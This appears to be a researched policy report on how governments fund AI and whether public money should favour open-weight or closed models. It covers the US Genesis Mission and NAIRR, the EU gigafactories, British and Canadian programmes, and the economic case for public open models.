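# Public funding of AI and the race to AGI: should state money favour open or closed development?

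## Open and closed models, public funding and the race to AGI

Governments pay for artificial intelligence (AI) by building computing centres, awarding research grants and buying services, and some politicians and economists have proposed that they also take shares in AI companies. People disagree about what this spending should produce. Some want models that anyone can download and alter. Others want a state-backed programme that restricts access to its best models, and still others would leave model-building to private investors or put public money into safety research. The disagreement is sharper because many participants believe that companies and countries are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If they are right, how a government spends its money could speed the race up, slow it down or hand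 its results to a rival.

### Weights and compute

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. Training starts with roughly random numbers and adjusts them, over trillions of fragments of text and other data, until the model's outputs fit the examples. The final numbers are the model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (a near-synonym for weights) and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is the same size and takes up 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model or train it further, for instance to remove habits that its developer put there on purpose.

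Compute is the processing power needed to produce a model's weights and then run them. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Nagar and Eaves (2025) explain in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that using more compute in training has historically made models much more capable, and that using more at run time also helps a finished model "reason" through hard problems. The chips are too expensive for universities to buy in the quantities that companies do.

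Small models help show how much computing training takes. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released a family of them in November 2026. The smallest, with 275 million parameters, took about a day of initial training on one server with eight chips, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. The largest, with 2.7 billion, took about a week on sixteen such servers. It used roughly a hundred times the chip time for ten times the parameters, because Ai2 also trained it on far more text. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about a thousand times larger than Ai2's largest model in the family.

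### From closed service to full release

Developers have more choices than "open" and "closed". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: a system only its developer can use, a staged release, a hosted application, access through a programming interface (API), downloadable weights, and full release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, uses a similar scale and adds a level at which customers can fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) without holding its weights. The debate over public funding is mostly about three positions on this scale, each of which has a current example.

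Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model, so customers can send it requests and receive answers but have no access to its weights. On 3 December 2026 it scored 368, the highest of any publicly available model, on the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used to compare models over time.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model on the same index, with a score of 337. Raschka measured the capability gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high, which was 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures probably understate the gap somewhat because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

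Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026 by two public Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre (CSCS), is fully open. According to CSCS (2026), outsiders can inspect its training data, code and development process, and its licence allows commercial use. The paper *Apertus* reports that the first version's developers used only openly available data and retroactively removed material from websites that had since opted out of automated collection. The developers do not claim that Apertus is a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its day. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

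### What "open source" requires

In everyday use, "open" covers both Kimi and Apertus. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a stricter definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must also provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

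Most "open" models fail on the data. For Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), analysts checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that OSI asks for. Volunteers who tried out the definition while OSI was drafting it got a similar result with older models. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and X's Grok among those that lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. Pythia and OLMo, two families of models built for research, passed. (OSI stresses that these were tests of the definition and that it does not certify models.)

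Licences are the other obstacle. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Willison credits Moonshot with calling the model "open weight" and never "open source". In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who has built fully open models, lists other conditions of this sort, such as branding duties and acceptable-use policies, and notes that courts have tested few of them. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University surveyed about 20,000 models and found that nearly 60% of those labelled "open" had no licence, which leaves users unsure what they may do (Open Source Initiative, *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, 2025). Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's figures have an OSI-approved licence, but Open Source Initiative's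 *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cautions that this does not make them open source AI.

OSI has also been criticised as too lenient. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold data "makes no sense". OSI answers that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the original data, and that requiring developers to publish all of it would rule out open source AI in fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing. Schneier also says the definition permits secret "mechanisms", but this is hard to reconcile with its text, which requires the full training code. His case on data is stronger, at least for some uses. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere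 in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, asked Kimi K3 to build an educational app about the major protests of history and got one with nothing from China. This was a single trial through Moonshot's own app, but Jasser's point is that the weights cannot reveal whether such events were missing from the data, or whether someone removed them or suppressed them afterwards. A school or ministry that wants to know what shaped a model therefore needs the data, even if a company that wants to adapt the model does not.

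### Which parts of AI are public goods

Economists call a good "public" if it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can be kept from using it. Nagar and Eaves give the usual reason for state support, which is that private firms supply too little of such goods because they struggle to earn money from them. The term does not imply that the good is beneficial, since a published recipe for a poison meets the definition as well as a published vaccine formula does.

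Whether AI is a public good depends on which part of it is meant. A published training method is close to a pure public good, because a thousand laboratories can use it at once and, patents aside, nobody can stop them. Weights are also non-rival, since copying the file costs almost nothing and takes nothing from the original holder. The developer decides whether they are excludable, and therefore whether they are a public good. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on guarded servers, whereas Moonshot lets everyone download Kimi's but excludes a few large companies by contract. Training data works in much the same way, except that more of the exclusion comes from copyright and privacy law.

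Computing time meets neither test for a public good. When one laboratory is using a chip, no other laboratory can use it, and the operator can refuse anyone access, even if the state owns the machine. Nagar and Eaves therefore treat compute as an input to public goods such as scientific knowledge. This distinction is useful, and it also explains why running a model costs money even when its weights are free to copy. Someone without the hardware for Kimi K3 has to rent it. Within hours of the release, seven companies were offering access, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $15 per million received.

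Paying for a computing centre and paying for a model are different decisions. A centre has limited capacity and its equipment wears out, so a government that builds one must decide who can use it, for how long and at what price. A model is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so a government that pays for one must decide whether to let other people copy it. Neither decision determines the other, since a developer can train a model at a public centre and never release it, and a ministry can rent private chips to produce a model that it gives away.

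### Ways to pay, and where the terms go

States can fund AI in at least six ways, and each gives officials a different point at which to require openness or prevent it.

| Instrument | What the money buys | Where the state can require openness | Where the state can forbid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Researchers' time and equipment | The grant agreement, which can name what to publish and under which licence | A clause that gives the agency a review before publication |
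| Shared computing | Time on a public or rented machine | The access agreement that users sign | Rules on which projects get in and what may leave the machine |
| Purchase | A service, or a model built to order | The contract's intellectual-property terms | Confidentiality terms or a security classification |
| Tax relief | A share of whatever a company chooses to spend | The tax law's test of eligibility | The same test, which is a blunt tool for either purpose |
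| Ownership | Shares, and perhaps board seats | Conditions of the investment, or later votes | A veto over release |
| State laboratory | Staff, buildings and machines | The laboratory's charter | Direct orders, or a security classification |

Nagar and Eaves report that the European Union sets such a condition for its shared supercomputers, which companies may apply to use if they commit to publishing their results. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes going further by attaching public-interest conditions to procurement as well as to computing time. If an agreement requires OSI's standard rather than just "open weights", the developer must release the training code and an account of the data as well as the weights. Terms are easier to agree before the money is paid, because a developer who wants it will accept conditions that they would resist a year after spending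 it. Withholding weights by mistake is easier to correct than releasing them by mistake, because a government can publish them later but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### What people mean by the race to AGI

The "race to AGI" is a contest in which each developer expects a large and perhaps lasting advantage from reaching AGI first. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The worry, known as race dynamics, is that a developer that fears losing will cut its safety work or move faster than it otherwise would. The competitors usually named are companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two countries, the United States and China. In Washington, the contest between the countries is also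 about whose models the world builds on. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* describes concern that American businesses' growing use of Chinese open models could weaken US leadership in AI. That concern is more about market share and dependence than about who reaches AGI first.

Developers do not agree on what AGI is, and it is unclear whether everyone is racing to build it. Nagar and Eaves write that China's government sees AI as a "new productive force" for economic growth, an aim that depends on wide use as much as on one breakthrough. Raschka's figure of 93 days suggests that a lead may not last long, although people who take the race seriously reply that a short lead could be enough if the leader's AI then speeds up the building of its successor. The idea of a race fits most countries poorly. *Public AI* observes that most national efforts cannot compete at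 the frontier, and it rejects an "arms race mentality". It still wants public models "as close as possible to the frontier", so it objects more to the motive than to the direction. These doubts weaken the idea of a single race with a single prize, but they do less to ease the worry about safety, because developers who merely believe that they are in a race will feel the same pressure to hurry.

### Three separate decisions

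Arguments about public funding of AI often conflate whether the state should fund AI, what it should fund, and whether it should release the result. A reason that applies to one of these questions may not apply to the others. The shortage of chips at universities is a reason to pay for computing time, but it doesn't settle what to do with the models that researchers train there. Weights cost nothing to copy, which favours releasing a model the public has already paid for but doesn't show that the model was worth paying for. A danger of misuse, if it is real, counts against publishing a particular set of weights, but the government could still fund the work and keep the weights private, or spend the money on something it can safely publish.

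## What governments now fund and on what terms

The main public programmes outside China mostly pay scientists to use AI or buy them computing time, and few pay anyone to train a general-purpose model. Their terms therefore seldom require developers to publish model weights or keep them private. Officials decide who may use the computers and what researchers must share afterwards. In the largest American programme, officials also accept free access to companies' models, which affects what researchers build on.

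### What Washington promised open models

The Trump administration set out its policy on open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, in a passage reproduced in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. The administration argued that start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments can run them on sensitive data, and that academics often need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. It also saw "geostrategic value" in open models because they could become global standards in parts of business and research. But it left the decision on release "fundamentally up to the developer" and limited the government's role to creating a supportive environment.

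It recommended modest steps. The government would help create a financial market for computing power, so that academics and start-ups could buy large amounts without signing long contracts. It would also work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data, and encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. None of these steps pays for an open model or requires a developer who takes public money to release one.

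Lambert, who had co-written Ai2's advice to the White House on the plan, welcomed it in Interconnects as a shift from the Biden administration. Biden's executive order had dealt with open models mainly by including them among the very large models that needed testing before release. But Lambert also argued that spreading computing across every university leaves too little in any one place to train a strong model, and that American companies gain little business value from releasing their models. Lambert proposed building up organisations that release strong open models and have no commercial conflict in doing so. Most of the federal money that followed has instead gone to access and applied science.

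### Computing time for researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and students access to computing, data sets and other support for AI work. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, started it as a pilot. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reported that the House of Representatives had passed a 2026 spending bill with $30 million for NAIRR. The same bill gave $1.85 billion to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so NAIRR is a small item even among the government's technology programmes.

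According to Lambert, the pilot has given many recipients small amounts of computing time, data and credits for companies' APIs. These amounts suit a doctoral student who wants to run experiments, but they are too small to train a frontier model. Some of the credits may also go toward queries to closed models, even though the resource exists to make AI research less dependent on private wealth.

Congress has not yet made NAIRR permanent. The CREATE AI Act would do so by establishing it in law. The bill had passed the full House science committee by June 2026, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), and it will lapse if Congress does not enact it by early January 2027. The committee's summary describes the aim as broader participation in AI development through access to computing power and data sets. It mentions no duty to release models trained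 with them.

In August 2026 NSF added a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs. State and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists will run the hubs together, and researchers, students and educators will get computing time, data and training. Programmes like this let researchers do either open or closed development, but those who get too little computing time to train a capable model must start from someone else's. They will usually pick one that the programme makes easy to use.

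### Where the Genesis Mission's money goes

The Genesis Mission is far larger. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which compares it to the Manhattan Project and describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance". The order requires the Department of Energy to build a shared platform that connects its supercomputers to federal scientific data, AI agents and models for particular sciences. The department is well suited to this because it runs 17 national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. The order does not call for a general-purpose model to compete with Claude or Kimi, so despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the mission is mainly a programme for applying AI.

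Published funding figures for the Genesis Mission cover different things. The Department of Energy announced over $320 million in December 2025 to begin building the platform and related capabilities, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). In March 2026 it invited research teams to compete for $293.76 million, and on 22 July it selected 278 projects. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives a much larger figure for the whole effort, which by then involved more than 15 agencies. That figure covers research awards, data sets, facilities and future competitions. The 278 projects belong to the $293.76 million competition, as MeriTalk also reported. That competition's budget equals less than 6% of the $5 billion.

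At least part of the $5 billion also seems to be existing research money redirected towards AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal funding for research would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

Most of the Department of Energy's first Genesis Mission awards give a team $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI improves a particular piece of scientific work. After six months, the department decides whether the team may compete for a larger award. *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the larger awards at roughly $6 million to $15 million over three years, though the department allows exceptions. The biggest project the department chose in July is a $60 million effort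 to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply.

Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies more often join as partners, and they make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The department expected companies to receive up to 20% of a project's requested budget, and they must pay at least 20% of their own research costs. Foreign institutions can join a team but not lead one, and a team that wants to pay a foreign partner should show that no American partner has the same skills or resources. Selection did not guarantee funding, since each team still had to negotiate an agreement. Nvidia said that by December 2026 the Genesis Mission had launched hundreds of projects from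 more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026).

### What Genesis researchers must release

The call for applications behind the 278 projects favours openness. Under the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), each team must write a data management and sharing plan that lists the software, data sets and models it will release under an open-source licence. The team must give a specific justification for any departure from the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Teams should also publish their results, and journal articles must be free to read.

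The department chose OSI's long-standing definition for software, however, rather than its 2024 definition for AI. The software definition covers licences and source code, so a team could probably satisfy it by putting a model's weights under a permissive licence without describing the training data. The plan also covers data sets, which partly makes up for this. A team that followed the default for everything it produced would come close to a fully open model, at least if it had also created the data.

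The timing of the plan weakens the preference. Teams applying for larger awards submit the plan with their application, but teams applying for small awards submit it only when they negotiate the award. Reviewers therefore cannot reward a team for promising to release its model when they rank the small projects, and the department expected most of the 2026 awards to be small.

Companies can also ask the department to treat some results as "protected data", meaning technical or commercial information that would count as confidential if a private party had produced it independently. The department can keep this information from the public for up to five years, and in some cases longer. A company could plausibly ask for this protection to cover model weights, although the department would have to agree. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so a model whose protection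 ends after five years will probably be of little interest to developers.

The government gets unlimited rights to most other data that teams produce, including the right to distribute copies to the public. Recipients may claim copyright in software, but the government keeps a free and irrevocable licence to copy it, adapt it and give it away. The government therefore often has the right, but no duty, to publish what it has funded, and could release a program later without paying for it again.

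A larger weakness is that these terms may not bind many recipients. The call lists its rules on publication and data rights among its administrative requirements, and it exempts the national laboratories, which lead nearly a third of the projects, from all administrative provisions. The laboratories' own contracts with the Department of Energy may contain similar duties. The call also says that its administrative provisions may not apply to awards made under "other transaction" authority, which lets the department negotiate intellectual property terms. The department later told applicants that it would use this authority for the awards, so the call's terms are better read as its opening position than as binding rules.

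The department set firmer terms for manufacturing. Under every type of agreement, recipients must make products based on a funded invention substantially in the United States, unless they show that this is not commercially feasible or obtain a waiver. No comparable requirement protects the release of models. The executive order requires the energy secretary to report to the president each year on the mission's publications, prototypes and commercialisation, but it does not require a count of the models, data sets or programs that teams have released. Without that count, Congress will find it hard to tell whether the open-source default has had any effect.

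### Where Genesis is closed by rule

The platform's terms differ from those of the research awards. The White House order requires the energy secretary to apply "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" to anyone who wants to use it. Outside collaborators must comply with rules on classification, privacy and export control before they can access the platform's data, models or computing environments. The secretary must also set policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments.

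Some of these restrictions would be hard to oppose. In its July announcement, the White House listed projects to speed up the design of nuclear weapon components and to trace nuclear material to its source. Another project will train models on veterans' health records and genomes. Few advocates of openness want the government to publish either kind of data, and a model's weights might reveal some of the data it was trained on.

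But the vetting rule applies to the mission's resources in general, including those for harmless subjects. A foreign chemist may be able to download a model that a Genesis team has released but unable to use the platform the team built it on. The department may also add successful models to its American Science Cloud, a shared resource for researchers. If a team treats this as a substitute for publishing the weights, only approved users will have access to the model. The call does not rule this out, because a team may depart from the default if it can justify doing so.

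### How free credits favour closed models

Companies also contribute to the Genesis Mission, mostly in kind. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had committed over $800 million, including computing credits, access to AI models and some direct funding. In October, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, with Anthropic and Google also contributing. Nvidia's pledge runs over five years, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*, so it averages $200 million a year.

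Not all of this favours closed models, since more than 60% of the pledged total comes from Nvidia and AMD, whose chips can run both open and closed models. The model companies' contributions are less neutral. Google Cloud (2026) committed $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits to researchers, and SecurityBrief US observed that giving credits instead of cash ties Google's support to its own products. Anthropic has described how Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research, and has offered support from its engineers. OpenAI's $200 million and Google's $40 million together equal about four-fifths of the budget for the department's own competition.

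Researchers with free access to a closed model have good reason to use it. It is probably better than the open alternatives, and a scientist looking for a new battery material does not need to inspect the weights. But suppose a team writes a program that sends each experimental result to a closed model and asks which experiment to try next. The team can comply with the call by releasing the program under an open-source licence, because the rule covers only what the team itself develops. Other laboratories must then buy access to the closed model to repeat the work, and they may not be able to repeat it if the company retires that version. The original team will also have to pay for access or rewrite its program once the credits run out.

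This outcome can arise without anyone intending it, because the government gets expensive tools for free and companies gain future customers, while the open-source default remains formally in place. The department could offset the effect by running strong open-weight models on its own supercomputers and offering them to the same teams, but it would then have to pay the computing costs that companies now cover.

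### Europe, Britain and Canada

The European Union's largest plan is for computing centres. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told EU leaders in November 2026 that Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. That sum is several times the Genesis Mission's $5 billion, but the two are not directly comparable because the Commission wants private investors to share the cost and most of the money would go into buildings and chips.

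Companies that use the EU's existing supercomputers must publish their results, but they could meet this rule by publishing a paper about a model without releasing its weights. Even this rule would be hard to impose at a gigafactory that depends on commercial customers, because a company that pays full price for computing time will expect to keep what it makes, as it would at a private data centre. The EU could reserve part of each gigafactory's capacity for users who accept a release condition, and the public share of the investment would give it grounds to ask for one.

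In June 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced funding to help open-source AI developers get access to computing, according to *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026). The funding's effect depends on whether officials count any model with downloadable weights as "open source" or apply OSI's stricter definition for AI, which few well-known models meet.

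Canada is paying for software that makes open models easier to use. In September 2026 its government announced support for a project by Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The project will produce an open standard for connecting the parts of an AI system, so that users can swap one part for another. It will also produce a working version that a hospital or small manufacturer can install on its own machines. Mozilla argues that installation and upkeep are a bigger obstacle than a lack of models, because 79% of developers who add AI features use open models but only 53% of teams get as far as a working product. The project started with $5 million, but Mozilla's announcement does not make clear whether the government or Mozilla provided it. Hypertec, a Canadian hardware company, is adding $1 million for the first year.

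The Canadian project costs very little because it uses models that others have already trained and released. Its users can keep their data in Canada, but they depend on foreign developers for new weights unless someone in Canada trains competitive ones. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus trained their own model, which costs more.

### Stated rules and unstated incentives

Whether a programme favours open or closed development depends on what it gives researchers as well as what it requires of them. Legislators can see a release clause and tighten or remove it. Free credits can influence a project just as much, but they do not appear in its release terms, so a government that is careful about those terms can easily overlook the credits. The table shows what each programme gives and requires.

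| Programme | Sum | Instrument | Access and release terms | Which way it leans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis research awards (US) | $293.76 million | Research agreements | Open-source release or a justification; up to five years' protection for some data, sometimes longer | Open by rule, with wide exceptions |
| Genesis platform (US) | Over $320 million in early awards | Shared computing and state laboratories | Vetting of users; classification and export-control rules | Closed by rule |
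| Company support for Genesis (US) | $2.4 billion | Donated tools and credits | Researchers get access; companies keep their models | Closed in practice where credits pay for closed models |
| NAIRR (US) | $30 million in the House's 2026 bill | Shared computing, data and credits | Access for researchers and students | Partly closed in practice, through credits |
| NSF regional hubs (US) | $100 million | Shared computing and training | Access for researchers, students and educators | Depends on the models each hub offers |
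| Gigafactories (EU) | About €30 billion, partly private | Computing centres | Companies must publish results on existing EU supercomputers | Open only if the EU extends that condition |
| Open-source computing offer (UK) | – | Computing access | Support for open-source developers | Open by rule, depending on the definition |
| Mila and Mozilla project (Canada) | $5 million at the start, plus $1 million from Hypertec | Project support | Open standard and free software | Open by rule |

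## The case for spending public money on open models

Few public AI programmes pay anyone to train a model that the public can download. A loose coalition of academics, non-profits and start-ups wants more of them to do so. Its members start from the principle that people should be able to use, inspect and change what their taxes paid for.

One argument for open models is fairness, because a clinic that buys access to a publicly funded model pays for it twice. Another is waste, because copying a model costs almost nothing, so a fee that keeps a school from using one deprives the school of something it could have had at almost no expense to anyone else. Secrecy similarly harms people who need to alter the model, for instance to retrain it for a language that its developer neglected. On this view, a government that has paid for a model should release it unless it has a good reason not to. To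 explain why the government should pay for a model at all, advocates rely on an older argument about scientific research.

### Why companies may release too few open models

The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that companies spend too little on basic research because much of the benefit goes to other people. A discovery often turns out to be useful in an industry the company isn't in, and competitors can read about it. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, pointed out in 1962 that knowledge does the most good when everyone can have it, because passing it on costs almost nothing, but then nobody pays the inventor. The usual remedy, a patent or a trade secret, lets the inventor charge, but some people who would have benefited then go without.

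Suppose a project costs C, earns P for the company that undertakes it, and is worth E to everyone else. The company will go ahead only if P is greater than C, but society gains whenever P + E is greater than C. The state therefore has a reason to pay for projects that cost between P and P + E, since they are worth doing but no company will do them.

Open models seem to be worth more to society than their developers can earn from them. A model might cost $20 million to train and be worth $100,000 to each of 500 organisations, or $50 million in all. Once its developer publishes the weights, any hosting company can sell access without having paid for the training, so competition should push the price towards the cost of the computing. If the developer earns $5 million from support contracts, it loses $15 million on a model that leaves society $30 million better off.

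The example probably overstates what a subsidy would achieve, because many of those organisations would otherwise pay for a closed model. The subsidy's real benefit is that it would serve users priced out of the closed model and allow uses that require the weights.

Developers can also recover more of their costs than the example assumes. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large resellers to negotiate terms, and other companies profit from what people buy alongside a free model. Nvidia sells chips, which every popular open model needs, and it has invested $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that plans to release open models, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a public letter supporting open weights in July 2026, and Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) suggests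 that they see open models as a source of demand.

Companies therefore do release open weights, and the shortage is clearer for training data. The Open Forum for AI, a coalition led by Carnegie Mellon University, warned the US government in a May 2025 letter that open data sets may not interest companies, because everyone can use them (OFAI, 2025). This fits Mozilla's finding that even notable open releases lack a full data recipe. A chip company gains when people download a model, but it gains little more if the developer also publishes the data. Publishing the data can also expose the developer to copyright claims. The market-failure argument is therefore stronger for data sets and fully open models than for open weights alone.

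### Arcee's search for investors

In late 2025 Arcee AI, a small Silicon Valley start-up, bet much of its remaining cash on building the best open-weight model it could, according to OODA Loop's *The Race to Build an American Alternative to Cheap AI From China*. The model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters. Dina's *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (2026) reports that Arcee puts the cost of all the models it built in 2025 at about $20 million, including salaries, data and computing.

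On 2 August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that most leading venture capital firms had refused to invest in Arcee. "Every tier-one VC pretty much said no," the company's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told the newspaper. PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* also quoted the remark.

凤凰网's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's article, reports that many investors doubted a company could earn real revenue from models it gives away. This is the investor's version of the market-failure argument. But some investors were protecting money they had already invested elsewhere. Joe Floyd of Emergence Capital, an early backer of Arcee, kept hearing from other funds that Arcee's success would damage their stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. Such funds could turn down a promising closed start-up for the same reason, so the problem is concentrated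 ownership, which competition policy may address better than a subsidy for openness.

Investors who wanted to back the best model had a further reason to hesitate, whatever they thought of openness. 凤凰网 notes that Trinity Large is far smaller than the leading models and trails those of OpenAI and Anthropic on many common benchmarks. Arcee did better on narrower comparisons. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* describes a later version as a rival to Anthropic's Claude Opus in agent tasks, where a model carries out a series of steps for its user. Still, McQuade, Arcee's chief executive, told Fortune that the company was "chasing" GLM Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so even he did not think Arcee led the open models.

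Six weeks after the Journal's article, Arcee announced new funding. A source told Garfinkle (2026, *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million*) that the round raised at least $150 million and valued the company at $1 billion before the new money. Its previous valuation was $240 million. Microsoft's venture fund and Vista Equity Partners took part, and Vista will have Arcee work with the companies it owns. Reflection had raised more than $2 billion before it released any model.

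Private investors therefore do fund some American open models, but they may fund fewer than would be worth having. Arcee's experience can't settle that, because a fair test would compare Arcee with a start-up that had an equally good model and kept it closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised far more, nearly two-thirds of the $255.5 billion invested in AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2026, but they also had better models.

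### Scrutiny, research and dependence on a few firms

Advocates also claim benefits that would not show up in a company's revenue, such as independent scrutiny. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that outsiders who test a closed model through its API often can't tell which version they are testing, or whether it behaves the same way with ordinary users. The developer can also monitor the tests and cut off access, whereas someone with the weights can test the same copy for years.

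Tan and colleagues say that to check a developer's safety claims, outsiders also need the training data and methods. The computer scientist James Landay makes a similar argument in Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). A government could also get scrutiny without publication by requiring developers who take public money to admit auditors, as Tan and colleagues suggest. Publication goes further because it lets anyone act as an auditor.

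Academic research is a better argument for release. Scientists who study the inner workings of a model must be able to read and alter its weights. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric runs open-weight models on shared machines so that researchers without large computers can do this work. Public computing has also produced models that other people build on. LAION, a non-profit, used public supercomputers in Germany and Italy to train openCLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Users have downloaded these models more than 60 million times, which shows demand but is a poor measure of how much the public benefited from the spending.

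Advocates worry about depending on a few firms because a company that releases open models can stop. Tan and colleagues cite reports that Meta would end its Llama family of open models with Llama 4, and note that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. Companies can also reverse such decisions. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights. The industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, adds that customers want to avoid being locked into one provider.

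But open models also depend on a small number of powerful backers. Nvidia agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for about $13 billion. *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some in the industry fear Nvidia will subtly tune open models to its own chips. People who have downloaded a model can keep using it if its developer withdraws it, but they have no guarantee that anyone will release a better one next year, so many advocates want a public institution with a lasting duty to release better models.

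### The public AI proposals

*Public AI*, a white paper published in May 2025 by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, sets out such a plan. It has the same title as the essay on the OECD's site and builds on earlier proposals from the Public AI Network, Mozilla and Vanderbilt University. Felix Sieker and three co-authors argue that governments should ensure that at least one fully open model is always nearly as capable as the best proprietary systems. They call it a "capstone model" and want smaller, specialised models around it. Governments would fund open-source developers, give them public computing time and pay to train people who can build and use the models. New public institutions would coordinate the work and help build shared data sets, with rules to stop companies from simply extracting value from the data.

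Democratic control is central to the plan. Anyone can alter their own copy of an open model, but this gives citizens no say in what the developer builds next. Sieker and colleagues therefore rank projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness", based on who controls them, what they are for and how open they are.

| Level | Their example | What is public about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PyTorch, Meta's software for building models | Access to the code |
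| 2 | Hugging Face's model-sharing site | Access, and a purpose that serves the public |
| 3 | The EU's AI Factories | Computing centres, in partnership with companies |
| 4 | Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech | A component made as a public good |
| 5 | Ai2's OLMo models | Model, data and code, but with commercial computing |
| 6 | Alia, Spain's national model family | Model, data and computing |

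PyTorch ranks lowest, even though it is open-source software, because a company developed it for its own ends. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face illustrates the concern that a site can serve the public well and still be sold without the public having a say.

### Who pays to run an open model

Tan, of the Public AI Network, and colleagues think releasing weights solves only part of the problem. They write that weights are "inert" until someone pays for the chips, software and staff that turn them into a working service. They compare an open model to a library where the books are free but the catalogue is so vast that visitors have to hire a guide. The books are a public good, but only people who can pay the guide get much use from them.

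Closed developers also have the advantage of learning from what their users ask and which answers they reject. When many companies host an open model, each keeps its own records, and the model's developer may see none of them.

They propose public funding for running and improving models as well as for the initial training. Public bodies or non-profits would host the models, everyone would have access, and companies would make commitments on openness and safety, under legal compulsion if necessary. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, already runs a small version of this. It uses computing time donated in several countries to offer free access to public models, including Switzerland's Apertus.

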